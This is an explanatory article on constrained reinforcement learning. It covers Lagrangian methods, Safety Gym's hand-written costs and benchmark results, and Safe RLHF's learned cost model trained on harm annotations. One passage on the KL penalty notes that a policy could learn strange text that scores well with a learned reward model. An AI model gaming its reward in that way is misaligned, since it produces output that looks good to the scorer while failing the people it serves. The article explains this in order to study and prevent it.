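# Hand-Written Safety Costs and Learned Cost Models in Constrained Reinforcement Learning

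## What do constrained reinforcement learning and RLHF each optimise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward that scores the result, and shifts towards behaviour that earns higher rewards. Engineers have used it to train Go and StarCraft players, robot controllers and, more recently, chat assistants. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost that scores how unsafe the behaviour was, and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit.

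In robot simulators, a designer usually writes the cost as a rule, for example one point for every moment in which the robot touches something it should avoid. No short rule identifies harmful answers from a language model, so researchers have trained a neural network on human judgements of harm and used its output as the cost. The rest of the training procedure is largely the same in both cases.

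### Policies, rewards and limits

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, define it by five items: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next after an action, a reward function $R$ that scores each such move, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the system chooses: it assigns a probability to each action in each state, and in current systems it is nearly always a neural network. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

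$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\right].$$

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, has two further items: a cost function $C$, which scores the same moves for danger, and a cost limit $d$. With $J_C(\pi)$ for the expected total cost, computed exactly as the reward is, the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

or in words: maximise expected reward subject to expected cost at most $d$. A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit.

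The standard reference, Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), is about controllers that must serve several objectives at once, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The cost can be any quantity that a function can score, not only harm. The theory takes $C$ and $d$ as given and offers no guidance on choosing them.

A limit on expected cost is only one way to write a safety requirement. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven, some of which require the limit to hold at every step or with probability one. It describes the expected-cost version as one of the most popular, for the practical reason that expected totals add up. For example, the expected total of "reward minus five times cost" equals the expected reward minus five times the expected cost. Researchers can therefore apply tools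 for unconstrained problems to constrained ones.

### The Lagrangian method

The borrowing goes by the name of the Lagrangian method. It folds reward and cost into one expression,

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr),$$

where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is a weight on the cost that may not go below zero. The method looks for the policy that makes $L$ large while the multiplier makes $L$ small. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and a growing $\lambda$ can drag $L$ down without end, so no such policy can win. If a policy respects the limit, the most damaging multiplier leaves the policy with its plain reward. The best policy under this contest is therefore the best policy within the limit.

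Training approximates the contest by alternating two steps.

1. *Policy update.* Hold $\lambda$ fixed, treat "reward minus $\lambda$ times cost" as if it were an ordinary reward, and improve the policy with any standard algorithm. A common choice is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which restricts how far one update can move the policy.
2. *Multiplier update.* Hold the policy fixed, measure its average cost, and set $\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\bigr)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.

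The second rule raises the multiplier while the cost is over the limit and lowers it while the cost is under. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation". This method is old but still in use. *SGPC* (2026), which proposes an additional constraint on policy updates, starts from the same two alternating steps and lists the algorithms that result from them, including PPO-Lag and SAC-Lag.

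### A delivery car with two routes

A delivery car, for example, might choose between a fast route and a slow one for each trip. The fast route earns a reward of 10 and causes an average of 0.3 collisions per trip. The slow route earns 6 and causes none. The designer sets a limit of 0.1 collisions per trip.

If the car takes the fast route on a share $p$ of its trips, it causes $0.3p$ collisions and earns $6 + 4p$ per trip on average. The limit allows $p$ to be at most one third, so the best policy randomly takes the fast route on one third of trips and earns 7.33 per trip. If the car had to take the same route on every trip, it could only take the slow one and would earn 6 per trip.

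In general, an optimal policy for a CMDP may need to choose some actions at random, whereas an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy without randomness. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves that with $M$ limits, some optimal policy needs at most $M$ more actions than a policy without randomness. The car has one limit and needs one extra action, the second route. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, acknowledges that randomisation is "just too hard to sell" in many applications, because people will ask who is responsible for the random choice.

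Suppose the designer replaces the limit with a fine for each collision. This fine is a penalty weight, meaning a weight on the cost that stays fixed during training. With a fine $f$, the fast route is worth $10 - 0.3f$ and the slow route is worth 6, so the two are equal at $f = 13.3$. With any smaller fine the car always takes the fast route and causes three times the permitted collisions, while with any larger fine it always takes the slow route and gives up 1.33 a trip that the limit would have allowed. At exactly 13.3, every mixture of the two routes scores the same, so even this fine does not make the car take the fast route on just one trip in three.

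The Lagrangian method avoids this problem because the fine never settles at one value. In this example, the fine starts at zero, the step size is 10, and the car chooses the better route in each round.

| Round | Fine per collision | Fast route after fine | Slow route | Choice | Change in fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 | 6 | fast | +2 |
| 2 | 2 | 9.4 | 6 | fast | +2 |
| 3 to 6 | 4 to 10 | 8.8 to 7.0 | 6 | fast | +2 each |
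| 7 | 12 | 6.4 | 6 | fast | +2 |
| 8 | 14 | 5.8 | 6 | slow | −1 |
| 9 | 13 | 6.1 | 6 | fast | +2 |
| 10 | 15 | 5.5 | 6 | slow | −1 |
| 11 | 14 | 5.8 | 6 | slow | −1 |
| 12 | 13 | 6.1 | 6 | fast | +2 |

From round 9 the fine cycles through 13, 15 and 14, and the car takes the fast route once in every three rounds. Over time it averages 0.1 collisions and a reward of 7.33 per trip.

The average over the rounds is right, although no single round has the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this. It requires rewards to reach a threshold instead of requiring costs to stay under one, so the signs in its update are reversed. It shows that a system that keeps updating its multipliers while it acts will meet its requirements in the long run, and that its reward will fall short of the best by at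 most an amount proportional to the step size. It also shows that one cannot stop at some round and claim that the policy from that round is near the best. If the car's training stopped after round 12, for example, the car would always take the fast route.

In practice, training changes the policy in small steps rather than jumping between extremes, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. In a simulation with one state and two actions, much like the car example, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* finds that only the quantity updated on the slower schedule settles. According to the post, nearly all papers with two schedules update the multiplier more slowly, and in that case the policy keeps swinging between its extremes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes controllers that make the multiplier overshoot less by reacting to the trend of the cost as well as its level.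 *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another such controller and also divides the combined objective by $1 + \lambda$, because a very large multiplier otherwise causes abrupt changes in the policy.

### Why state a limit and not a fine?

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to write down safety requirements, and released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, to go with the proposal. The first reason they gave, in an argument that did much to shape current practice, is that nobody can compute the right penalty for unsafe behaviour from the desired level of safety before training. If the penalty is too small, the system learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the system may learn to do nothing at all.

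In the example, the critical fine of 13.3 is the reward gap between the routes divided by the collision rate of the fast one. A designer would need to know both numbers to set it, and the car is in training because nobody knows them. If the reward for the fast route rises to 20, the critical fine rises to 46.7. If better brakes halve the fast route's collisions, the fine doubles to 26.7. The acceptable collision rate stays at 0.1 in both cases. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives a similar example of a self-driving car rewarded for each trip and fined for each collision, and describes the constrained approach as one in which "we pick outcomes" and the algorithm finds the trade-off.

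Theory also supports the argument. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third region between them. A policy that tosses a fair coin at every choice solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards reliably produces this policy. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) similarly shows that a reward function that stays the same over time cannot express a wide class of problems that includes CMDPs.

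How much this matters depends on the case. The car flips between extremes because it has only two routes. If a third route earned 9 and caused 0.1 collisions, any fine between 5 and 30 would make the car take it on every trip, which would meet the limit exactly and earn more than any mixture of the other two. A designer with a rough sense of the stakes could hit that range by luck or after a few trials. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties, acknowledges that a fixed penalty is simpler to train with and often gives a serviceable result, while constrained training may oscillate or even diverge. The paper objects to letting that convenience justify trading off a requirement that was never meant to be negotiable.

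Ray, Achiam and Amodei give a second reason for using constraints, which the example supports less well. They point out that a fixed fine, even a perfect one, concerns only the finished policy, whereas a robot that learns in the real world should also be safe while it learns, and they hold that constraints deal with this too. The plain Lagrangian method does not guarantee safety during learning. The car spent its first seven rounds at three times the limit because the fine had to rise from zero before it had any effect. They also note that standard methods that learn only from fresh experience have to keep meeting unsafe events to learn about them. The strongest argument for limits is about specification, because a designer, an insurer or a regulator can discuss a collision rate but not a fine in units of reward.

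### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A delivery firm can use the number of parcels delivered as a reward, but nobody has a formula for a good answer to a question, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward learned from people. Training begins with a language model that already follows instructions passably, called the reference model. It writes two or more responses to each of many prompts, and human annotators say which they prefer.

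The next step turns these verdicts into scores by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $R(x, y)$, and the probability that people prefer response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}.$$

The reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. The formula converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that an annotator chooses one over the other. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95. Training adjusts the network so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices annotators made. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the annotator's choice.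 If one response is ahead by one point, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator chose it and 1.31 when they chose the other.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score for a prompt changes no prediction. Comparisons therefore determine which response ranks higher and roughly by how much, but not where zero lies on the scale. A reward doesn't need a fixed zero, because training the policy only requires knowing which responses score higher. But a limit on a cost is meaningful only if the zero is fixed, so a designer could not set one for a cost learned from comparisons alone.

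In the last stage the language model becomes the policy. The prompt plays the part of the state, the response plays the part of the action, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(x, y)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr).$$

The second term is a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the trained policy gives every response the same probability as the reference model does, and it grows as the two distributions move apart. The reward model was trained on responses like the reference model's, and its scores are unreliable for text that is very different. Without the penalty, the policy could learn to produce strange text that scores well. The weight $\beta$ is often a penalty weight in the sense used above, which the designer sets once.

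Plain RLHF has no separate cost. If annotators weigh harm at all, they weigh it together with usefulness in a single judgement, so the trade-off between the two is implicit in their choices and no designer has stated it. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) note in *Safe RLHF* that the two aims often conflict, since a refusal may be perfectly safe but help no one. Their method trains a second network, a learned cost model, on judgements of harm alone and uses its output in the Lagrangian method just described. Apart from reversed signs, their combined objective has the same form as the one Ray and colleagues used for simulated robots.

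Ray and colleagues wrote in 2019 that techniques for learning rewards from human data could also learn costs, and they recommended research on the combination. The optimiser needs a number for each step or response and a limit on its average, and it works the same way whether the number comes from a designer's rule or a neural network. For the delivery car, a cost of 1 is a collision, and a limit of 0.1 is one collision in ten trips. A cost of 1 from a learned cost model has no such unit, since it is the output of a network that has generalised from annotators' opinions. *Position* argues for constraints but lists as a counterargument that some proxy quantities have no clear threshold.

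## How is a safety cost written by hand, and do agents obey it?

Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, has one of the best-known hand-written costs. A robot crosses a cluttered floor to do a job, and the simulator adds one point to the cost at every time step in which the robot does anything on a short list of unsafe behaviors. The reward does not depend on the clutter, so a robot trained on reward alone has no reason to avoid it.

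### One point for each unsafe step

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves on a flat plane, with one motor for turning and one for driving. Car has two wheels with separate motors, which it must coordinate even to go straight. Doggo has four legs and twelve joint controls. Each robot can do three tasks. In Goal, it moves to a marked circle, which then moves to a new location. In Button, it presses the highlighted one of several buttons, and in Push, it pushes a box into a circle. The robot earns a reward for each success and for progress toward it.

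Five kinds of object or area can add to the cost.

| Element | What it is | What costs a point |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the floor with no physical substance | Entering it |
| Vase | A small block that stands for something fragile | Touching or moving it |
| Pillar | A rigid, fixed obstacle | Touching it |
| Button | Any button except the highlighted one | Pressing it |
| Gremlin | An object that moves about quickly | Touching it |

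Each is difficult in its own way. A hazard does nothing to stop the robot, a wrong button can pass for a goal, and a robot has to keep out of a gremlin's path. The default cost at step $t$ is the same for all five:

$$c_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the robot does something unsafe at step } t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The simulator reports a cost for each kind of element and an overall cost, which in the benchmark is 1 if anything unsafe happened at that step. A robot that knocks two vases while standing in a hazard therefore receives the same overall cost as one that brushes a pillar. As Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) point out in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, the total also does not distinguish one long violation from several short ones. The list of costs is also incomplete, since a robot in the easier Goal tasks incurs no cost for hitting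 a vase.

In Ray and colleagues' framework, the environment supplies the cost of each step, the algorithm determines what to constrain (for example, the expected total cost or the probability of a very high total), and the human designer sets the limit. They justify having a limit by noting that most safety requirements have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further doesn't make the system usefully safer.

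### The price of obedience in 2019

The benchmark has 18 environments with a cost, one for each combination of three robots, three tasks and two densities of clutter. Nine more have no unsafe elements, so that researchers can check whether an algorithm can do the tasks at all. The simulator changes the layout at the start of every episode, which prevents a robot from memorising a safe route. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost limit was 25 in every environment, so a robot met the limit if it did something unsafe in no more than 2.5% of its steps on average. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. Each algorithm trained with three random seeds in each environment.

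Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms. PPO and its predecessor TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) were trained on the reward alone. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian added the cost through a Lagrange multiplier. At every update, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) uses simple approximations of how reward and cost will respond to calculate the small policy change that should raise the reward most while keeping the cost within the limit. It does not carry a multiplier over from one update to the next.

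The scores are relative to PPO's in the same environment, so a return of 0.24 means 24% of PPO's reward. Violation is the amount by which an agent's cost exceeds the limit, divided by the amount by which PPO's does. If PPO's cost were 125, for example, a violation of 0.026 would mean a cost of 27.6, and a violation of 0.593 would mean a cost of 84.3. The cost rate is the average cost per step over the whole of training, so it includes accidents from when the robot was still learning.

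| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

PPO-Lagrangian came close to the cost limit but lost about three quarters of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but removed only about 40% of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues ranked any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it, so by that standard the Lagrangian methods did better. This result contradicted the paper that had introduced CPO two years earlier. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's poor result to errors in its approximations and inferred that the earlier tests had been easier. Their version of CPO also lacked the original's learned predictor of failures, and they warned that their hand-tuned settings might not show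 any of the algorithms at its best.

The return of 0.24 overstates how much return an agent must give up to be safe. Some loss is expected, because a robot that drives straight through hazards will usually reach more goals than one that goes round them. But much of the loss came from a failure to learn. PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.348 with the Point robot, 0.373 with Car and 0.0 with Doggo. Doggo learned to walk and earned high rewards without a cost limit, but made no useful progress with one. A robot that barely moves can easily stay within the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian earned more than PPO-Lagrangian and violated the limit less, so a better trade-off between return and safety was possible. PPO-Lagrangian's return was also lower in environments with denser clutter (0.126) than in sparser ones (0.354).

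*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a later benchmark built partly on Safety Gym, shows the same dependence on the robot. It set the cost limit at zero and built every method on the same TRPO base. The table shows average reward and cost per episode for two robots that had to reach goals among eight hazards.

| Algorithm | Point: reward | Point: cost | Walker (two legs): reward | Walker: cost |
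|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 26.2 | 7.5 | 56.7 | 9.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.5 | 2.5 | 33.8 | 3.4 |
| CPO | 25.9 | 3.2 | 51.9 | 8.0 |

With the Point robot, both constrained methods cut the cost by more than half with almost no loss of reward. With the Walker robot, TRPO-Lagrangian cut the cost by about two thirds and lost 40% of the reward. CPO kept nearly all the reward, but most of the cost remained. Neither method reduced the cost to zero with either robot. TRPO-Lagrangian was safer in practice, even though it has no guarantee and CPO has a theoretical bound on how far an update can exceed the cost limit.

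### Do agents meet such limits now?

The 2019 scores are out of date, and researchers have since extended Safety Gym. Safety-Gymnasium adds robots, tasks and algorithms. Other work trains agents offline, on a fixed set of recorded runs. This avoids accidents during training because the agents do not act while learning, but it also means they cannot try anything that is missing from the recordings.

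Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared ten offline methods on DSRL, a public collection of recordings from Safety Gym and two other simulators. Their own method, RCDT, trains a network to predict the next action from the recent past, a target for the reward still to earn, and the cost still allowed. Training also penalizes cost, with a weight that adjusts like a Lagrange multiplier. Because the allowed cost is an input to the network, an operator can choose the limit after training. Bai and colleagues tested the same policy on the Safety Gym tasks at limits of 20, 40 and 80, and reported the cost as a multiple of the limit, averaged over the three limits.

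In nine of these tasks, which use the Point and Car robots, RCDT stayed within the cost limit on six. Its worst result was 2.46 times the limit, on a task that rewards Car for following a circular route and adds a cost when it crosses a boundary. None of the ten methods met the limit on that task or on an easier version of it.

More cautious methods did better on safety and worse on reward. TraC, which sorts the recordings into desirable and undesirable runs and imitates the desirable ones, was within the limit on seven of the nine tasks. So was BC-Safe, which imitates the safer recordings. On the harder Goal task for Point, with return measured on a scale from the worst recorded run to the best, RCDT had a return of 0.61 and a safety cost of 1.78 times the limit, while TraC had a return of 0.31 and a safety cost of 0.59 times the limit. As with CPO and the Lagrangian methods in 2019, the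 method with the higher reward broke the limit.

The averaging makes these results look slightly better than they are. A policy with a cost of 30 at all three settings would score 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, for an average of 0.875. It would count as safe despite exceeding the strictest limit by 50%. RCDT's average was 0.99 on three of its six successes, so it is unlikely to have met all three limits every time.

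Bai and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect failures. The cost a policy incurs can differ greatly from the cost the operator requested when few recorded runs combine the requested reward and cost, for example high reward at low cost. This problem is specific to offline training, so the results provide little evidence about robots that can practise in the simulator. They do show that recent methods still fail on some simple tasks with a fully specified cost.

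### Costs from distances and from rules

The 0/1 cost has a practical drawback, which is that the robot learns nothing about a hazard until it is in it. The cost can instead be a continuous function of the distance to the boundary of the unsafe region, as Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022) note in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A designer might, for example, write

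$$c = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{x}{0.5}\right),$$

where $x$ is the distance to the nearest hazard in metres. The cost is zero beyond half a metre, 0.5 at a quarter of a metre and 1 at contact. The robot now gets a warning as it approaches, but the limit becomes harder to interpret. A total of 25 could mean 25 steps in contact with hazards or 50 steps at a distance of a quarter of a metre with no contact at all. With the 0/1 cost, it always means 25 unsafe steps.

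Other hand-written costs apply thresholds to different quantities. In the DSRL collection, some walking robots incur a cost when they exceed a speed limit, and simulated cars incur one for collisions and for leaving the road.

All of these costs depend on what is happening at one moment, but some unsafe behaviour is a pattern over time. In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) express such patterns in a formal language, which is an exactly defined set of permitted or forbidden sequences. One of their rules forbids dithering, defined as moving left, right, left, right, or the reverse. They compile each rule into a cost function with three parts.

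1. *Translation.* A function turns each state and action into a symbol, here "left" or "right".
2. *Recognition.* A finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed set of internal states, reads the symbols one at a time. After a left it is in one state, after a left and a right in another, and so on. The fourth matching move takes it to a state that stands for a violation, and a move that fits neither pattern returns it to the start.
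3. *Cost.* The designer assigns a number to each state of the automaton, typically zero everywhere except at a violation.

The policy also receives the automaton's current state as an input. Without it, the robot's inputs would not determine whether its next move would complete a forbidden pattern, so the problem would not be Markov in the sense defined earlier.

Quint and colleagues applied the same method to Safety Gym. Their automaton read the robot's distance sensors, sorted the strongest reading into one of ten bands, and registered a violation on contact, exactly as Safety Gym does. Only the additional input to the policy was new. With PPO-Lagrangian and a limit of 25, this input lowered the violation score in nine of twelve environments. When the Point robot had to push a box among sparse clutter, the score fell from 0.496 to 0.042 and the return from 0.692 to 0.549. The score rose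 in the other three environments, in one case from 0.009 to 0.147. The way a designer presents a rule to the policy can therefore greatly affect how well the agent obeys it, even when the rule stays the same.

The automaton can also provide a warning like that of a distance-based cost. Quint and colleagues estimate from the robot's own runs how many steps usually separate each automaton state from a violation, and convert this number into a danger score,

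$$\Phi = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{\text{expected steps to violation}\,/\,\text{baseline}}.$$

The baseline is the episode length divided by the limit, which for Safety Gym is 1,000 / 25 = 40 steps. A state 80 steps from a violation then has a danger score of 0.25, and a state 10 steps away has a score of 0.84. A robot that moves from the safer state to the more dangerous one receives a warning penalty of roughly the difference, 0.59, scaled by a constant, and the penalty is reversed if it retreats. The reversal is meant to let these warnings speed up learning without changing which policy is best. In Safety Gym, this raised the return at a given cost only when the penalty on cost was small. The method learns from data only how close each state is to a violation, and the designer still defines what counts as a violation.

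When the limit is zero, the automaton can be used to block actions. Before the robot acts, the system checks whether the chosen action would put the automaton in a violating state, and if so it tries the next best action. This guarantees obedience as long as some permitted action always exists, as it did for the rules Quint and colleagues tested. For a rule such as "do not hit the vase", the method does not work without a model of the environment, because a robot moving too fast may have no safe action left.

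### The case for writing the cost down

People who favour hand-written costs see them as a continuation of ordinary safety engineering. Ray and colleagues point out that engineers make a system safe by identifying hazards and keeping the system away from circumstances that lead to harm. A cost function is a list of such circumstances that a training algorithm can use. An engineer can read Safety Gym's list in a minute, object to it and correct it. A tester can place a robot on a hazard and check that the cost is 1 before training begins.

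A safety cost can also be written in a formal language. Quint and colleagues note that engineers already use these languages in safety-critical systems, that software can verify safety properties written in them before the system runs, and that checking a rule while it runs takes little computation. An outside body could also use a written cost. OpenAI suggested in 2019 that developers might eventually measure a system's safety as they now measure its performance, and that governments could base standards on such measurements.

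A written cost also needs no annotators, because the simulator calculates it at every step. A single run with Point has 10 million steps, and a person who judged one step per second without a break would need 116 days to label them all. A learned cost model needs far fewer labels because it generalises from a sample, but it still needs some, and the designer has to trust the generalisation. A written rule assigns the same cost to the same event throughout training, and it can also carry over from one task to another. Ray and colleagues expect learned costs to carry over in this way. Their example is a cost for physically striking a human, which is relevant whatever the robot is building. The argument applies at least as well to a written cost.

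These advantages apply to the rule, not to the policy trained on it. Software can prove that an automaton recognises every instance of dithering, but unless the system blocks actions directly, only tests of the trained robot show how often it dithers. Quint and colleagues describe verifying the safety of learned controllers as challenging. A hand-written cost is also easier to compute in a simulator, which stores the exact position of every vase. A physical robot has to detect contact through its sensors, and if it needs a neural network to recognise a vase, part of its hand-written cost is learned.

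## How does Safe RLHF learn a cost from human judgements, and what did it achieve?

Safe RLHF replaces the simulator's count of unsafe steps with the output of a network trained on human judgements of harm. Dai and colleagues at Peking University describe it as the first method to combine constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF. In 2023 they tested it on Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that gave harmful responses to about half of their test prompts.

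### What the annotators decide

A round of data collection starts with about 5,000 prompts. Many come from public collections that researchers wrote to provoke harmful replies, while more than a quarter are unrelated to safety. The model being trained writes three to six different responses to each prompt, and annotators judge them in two stages.

1. *Safety label.* An annotator reads one prompt with one response and checks the exchange against 14 written categories of harm. The response gets the label "safe" only if it poses no risk in any of them.
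2. *Rankings.* An annotator compares responses to the same prompt and ranks them twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

The categories cover hate speech; discrimination; violence; financial and property crime; privacy violations; drugs and weapons; non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying; sexually explicit material; controversial politics; misinformation about ethics, law and safety; terrorism and organised crime; self-harm; animal abuse; and child abuse.

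The annotation scheme comes from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset that the same group built alongside Safe RLHF. Annotators label the prompt and response together, so an exchange that begins with an alarming question counts as safe if the response removes the risk.

The helpfulness ranking ignores harm. In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, a user wants help to become a serial killer, and one response refuses while the other gives advice. Annotators should rank the advice as more helpful and the refusal as more harmless, and label the advice harmful and the refusal safe. In ordinary RLHF, annotators give only one overall preference, so two people who agreed on how helpful and harmful each response was could still choose different responses because they weighed helpfulness and harm differently.

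Researchers wrote part of this learned cost by hand. They chose the 14 categories, and Ji and colleagues also required every safe response to rank above every harmful one for harmlessness. Annotators see the first-stage labels when they rank, so a harmlessness ranking adds information only when both responses have the same label.

The research team also set the standard for annotators. About 200 candidates took a test, and the 70 whose answers matched at least 90% of the team's answer key joined the project. The researchers then checked at least a tenth of each batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% of the sampled judgements. They did not aim for full agreement, partly because this would have added more of their own biases to the data. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators had similar cultural backgrounds, which may have narrowed the preferences in the data.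 They also acknowledge that the 14 categories overlap and may miss some kinds of harm.

The full BeaverTails dataset has 333,963 safety labels for 99,734 distinct exchanges, so about three annotators labelled each one. They agreed on 81.68% of the safety labels, which record whether a response is harmful, but on only 62.39% of comparisons of which response was more helpful and 60.91% of comparisons of which was more harmless. Random answers would agree about 50% of the time on each.

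### How the labels fix the zero

The cost model is a copy of LLaMA-7B, the language model Alpaca is based on, with a new final layer that outputs a single number. This number is the cost $C$ of a response to a given prompt, and it should be higher for more harmful responses. The reward model has the same design and learns from the helpfulness rankings with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

Since rankings alone cannot fix the zero that a cost limit needs, Dai and colleagues add a term for each safety label. For one pair of responses, the loss is

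$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(C_{\text{more}} - C_{\text{less}}) \;-\; \log\sigma(s_{\text{more}}\,C_{\text{more}}) \;-\; \log\sigma(s_{\text{less}}\,C_{\text{less}}),$$

where $C_{\text{more}}$ is the cost of the response that the annotator ranked as more harmful, $C_{\text{less}}$ is the cost of the other, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The sign $s$ is +1 for a response with a harmful label and −1 for a response with a safe label. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss for the ranking. The other two are small when harmful responses have positive costs and safe responses have negative ones.

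Suppose the cost model gives a harmful response a cost of 1 and a safe response to the same prompt a cost of −2. The table shows the loss for this pair and the loss if both costs were three points higher.

| Term | Costs of 1 and −2 | Costs of 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | $-\log\sigma(3)$ = 0.049 | $-\log\sigma(3)$ = 0.049 |
| Label of the harmful response | $-\log\sigma(1)$ = 0.313 | $-\log\sigma(4)$ = 0.018 |
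| Label of the safe response | $-\log\sigma(2)$ = 0.127 | $-\log\sigma(-1)$ = 1.313 |
| Total | 0.489 | 1.380 |

The ranking term is the same in both columns because the gap between the two costs is three points in each. The total nearly triples because the safe response now has a positive cost. In the first column, most of the loss comes from the harmful response, whose cost is just above zero, so training would mainly push that cost up.

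The label terms follow from the Bradley-Terry model. If we assume that every prompt has a response exactly on the border between safe and harmful, with a cost of zero, then a harmful label amounts to a comparison in which the real response is more harmful than the borderline one. The Bradley-Terry formula gives this outcome a probability of $\sigma(C - 0) = \sigma(C)$. A safe label is the opposite outcome, with a probability of $\sigma(-C)$. The loss therefore consists of three comparisons, one between the two real responses and one between each of them and the borderline response. Nobody needs to write the borderline response, since the formula uses only its cost.

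The formula also gives the costs a rough meaning. A cost of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that an annotator would call the response harmful, and a cost of −2 to a 12% chance. These probabilities are approximate because the costs also have to fit the rankings, and because the researchers added a small penalty on squared costs in the second and third rounds of training, which pulls all costs towards zero. The sign of a cost is easier to interpret than its size, since at zero the network predicts that harmful and safe labels are equally likely.

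To check whether the labels were necessary, Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on the first round's harmlessness rankings alone. It predicted 69.5% of rankings and 55.4% of safety labels correctly. Adding the label terms raised these figures to 74.47% and 95.62%. Without labels, the costs of safe and harmful responses overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them, because a model trained only on rankings can put the border between safe and harmful at a different cost for each prompt. At least some of the roughly five-point gain in ranking accuracy probably comes from the rule that safe responses rank above harmful ones, since a model that predicts the labels correctly can rank every pair containing one safe and one harmful response.

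### Training the policy

During reinforcement learning, the reward and cost models each score a complete response. Dai and colleagues began with the requirement that every response have a cost of zero or less, but relaxed it to a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce the stricter version. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. In their conference slides, they describe the lower limit as a way "to overshoot the constraint", meaning that it keeps the average cost some distance below zero.

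The policy update maximises

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[C]}{1+\lambda} \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr),$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier and the last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. The division by $1+\lambda$ turns the two weights into shares. At $\lambda = 1$, reward and cost count equally, while at $\lambda = 9$ the cost has 90% of the weight. The drift penalty keeps the same weight, $\beta = 0.1$, however large the multiplier becomes. The researchers also mixed in some of Alpaca's original instruction-following examples, a common way to stop a model from losing its general skills during reinforcement learning.

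The multiplier follows a slightly different rule from the one in the delivery-car example:

$$\ln\lambda \;\leftarrow\; \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,\bigl(\bar{C} - \text{limit}\bigr).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size and $\bar{C}$ is a moving average of recent costs. Costs vary from batch to batch partly because the prompts differ. The moving average smooths out this noise, but it also delays the multiplier's response to real changes in cost.

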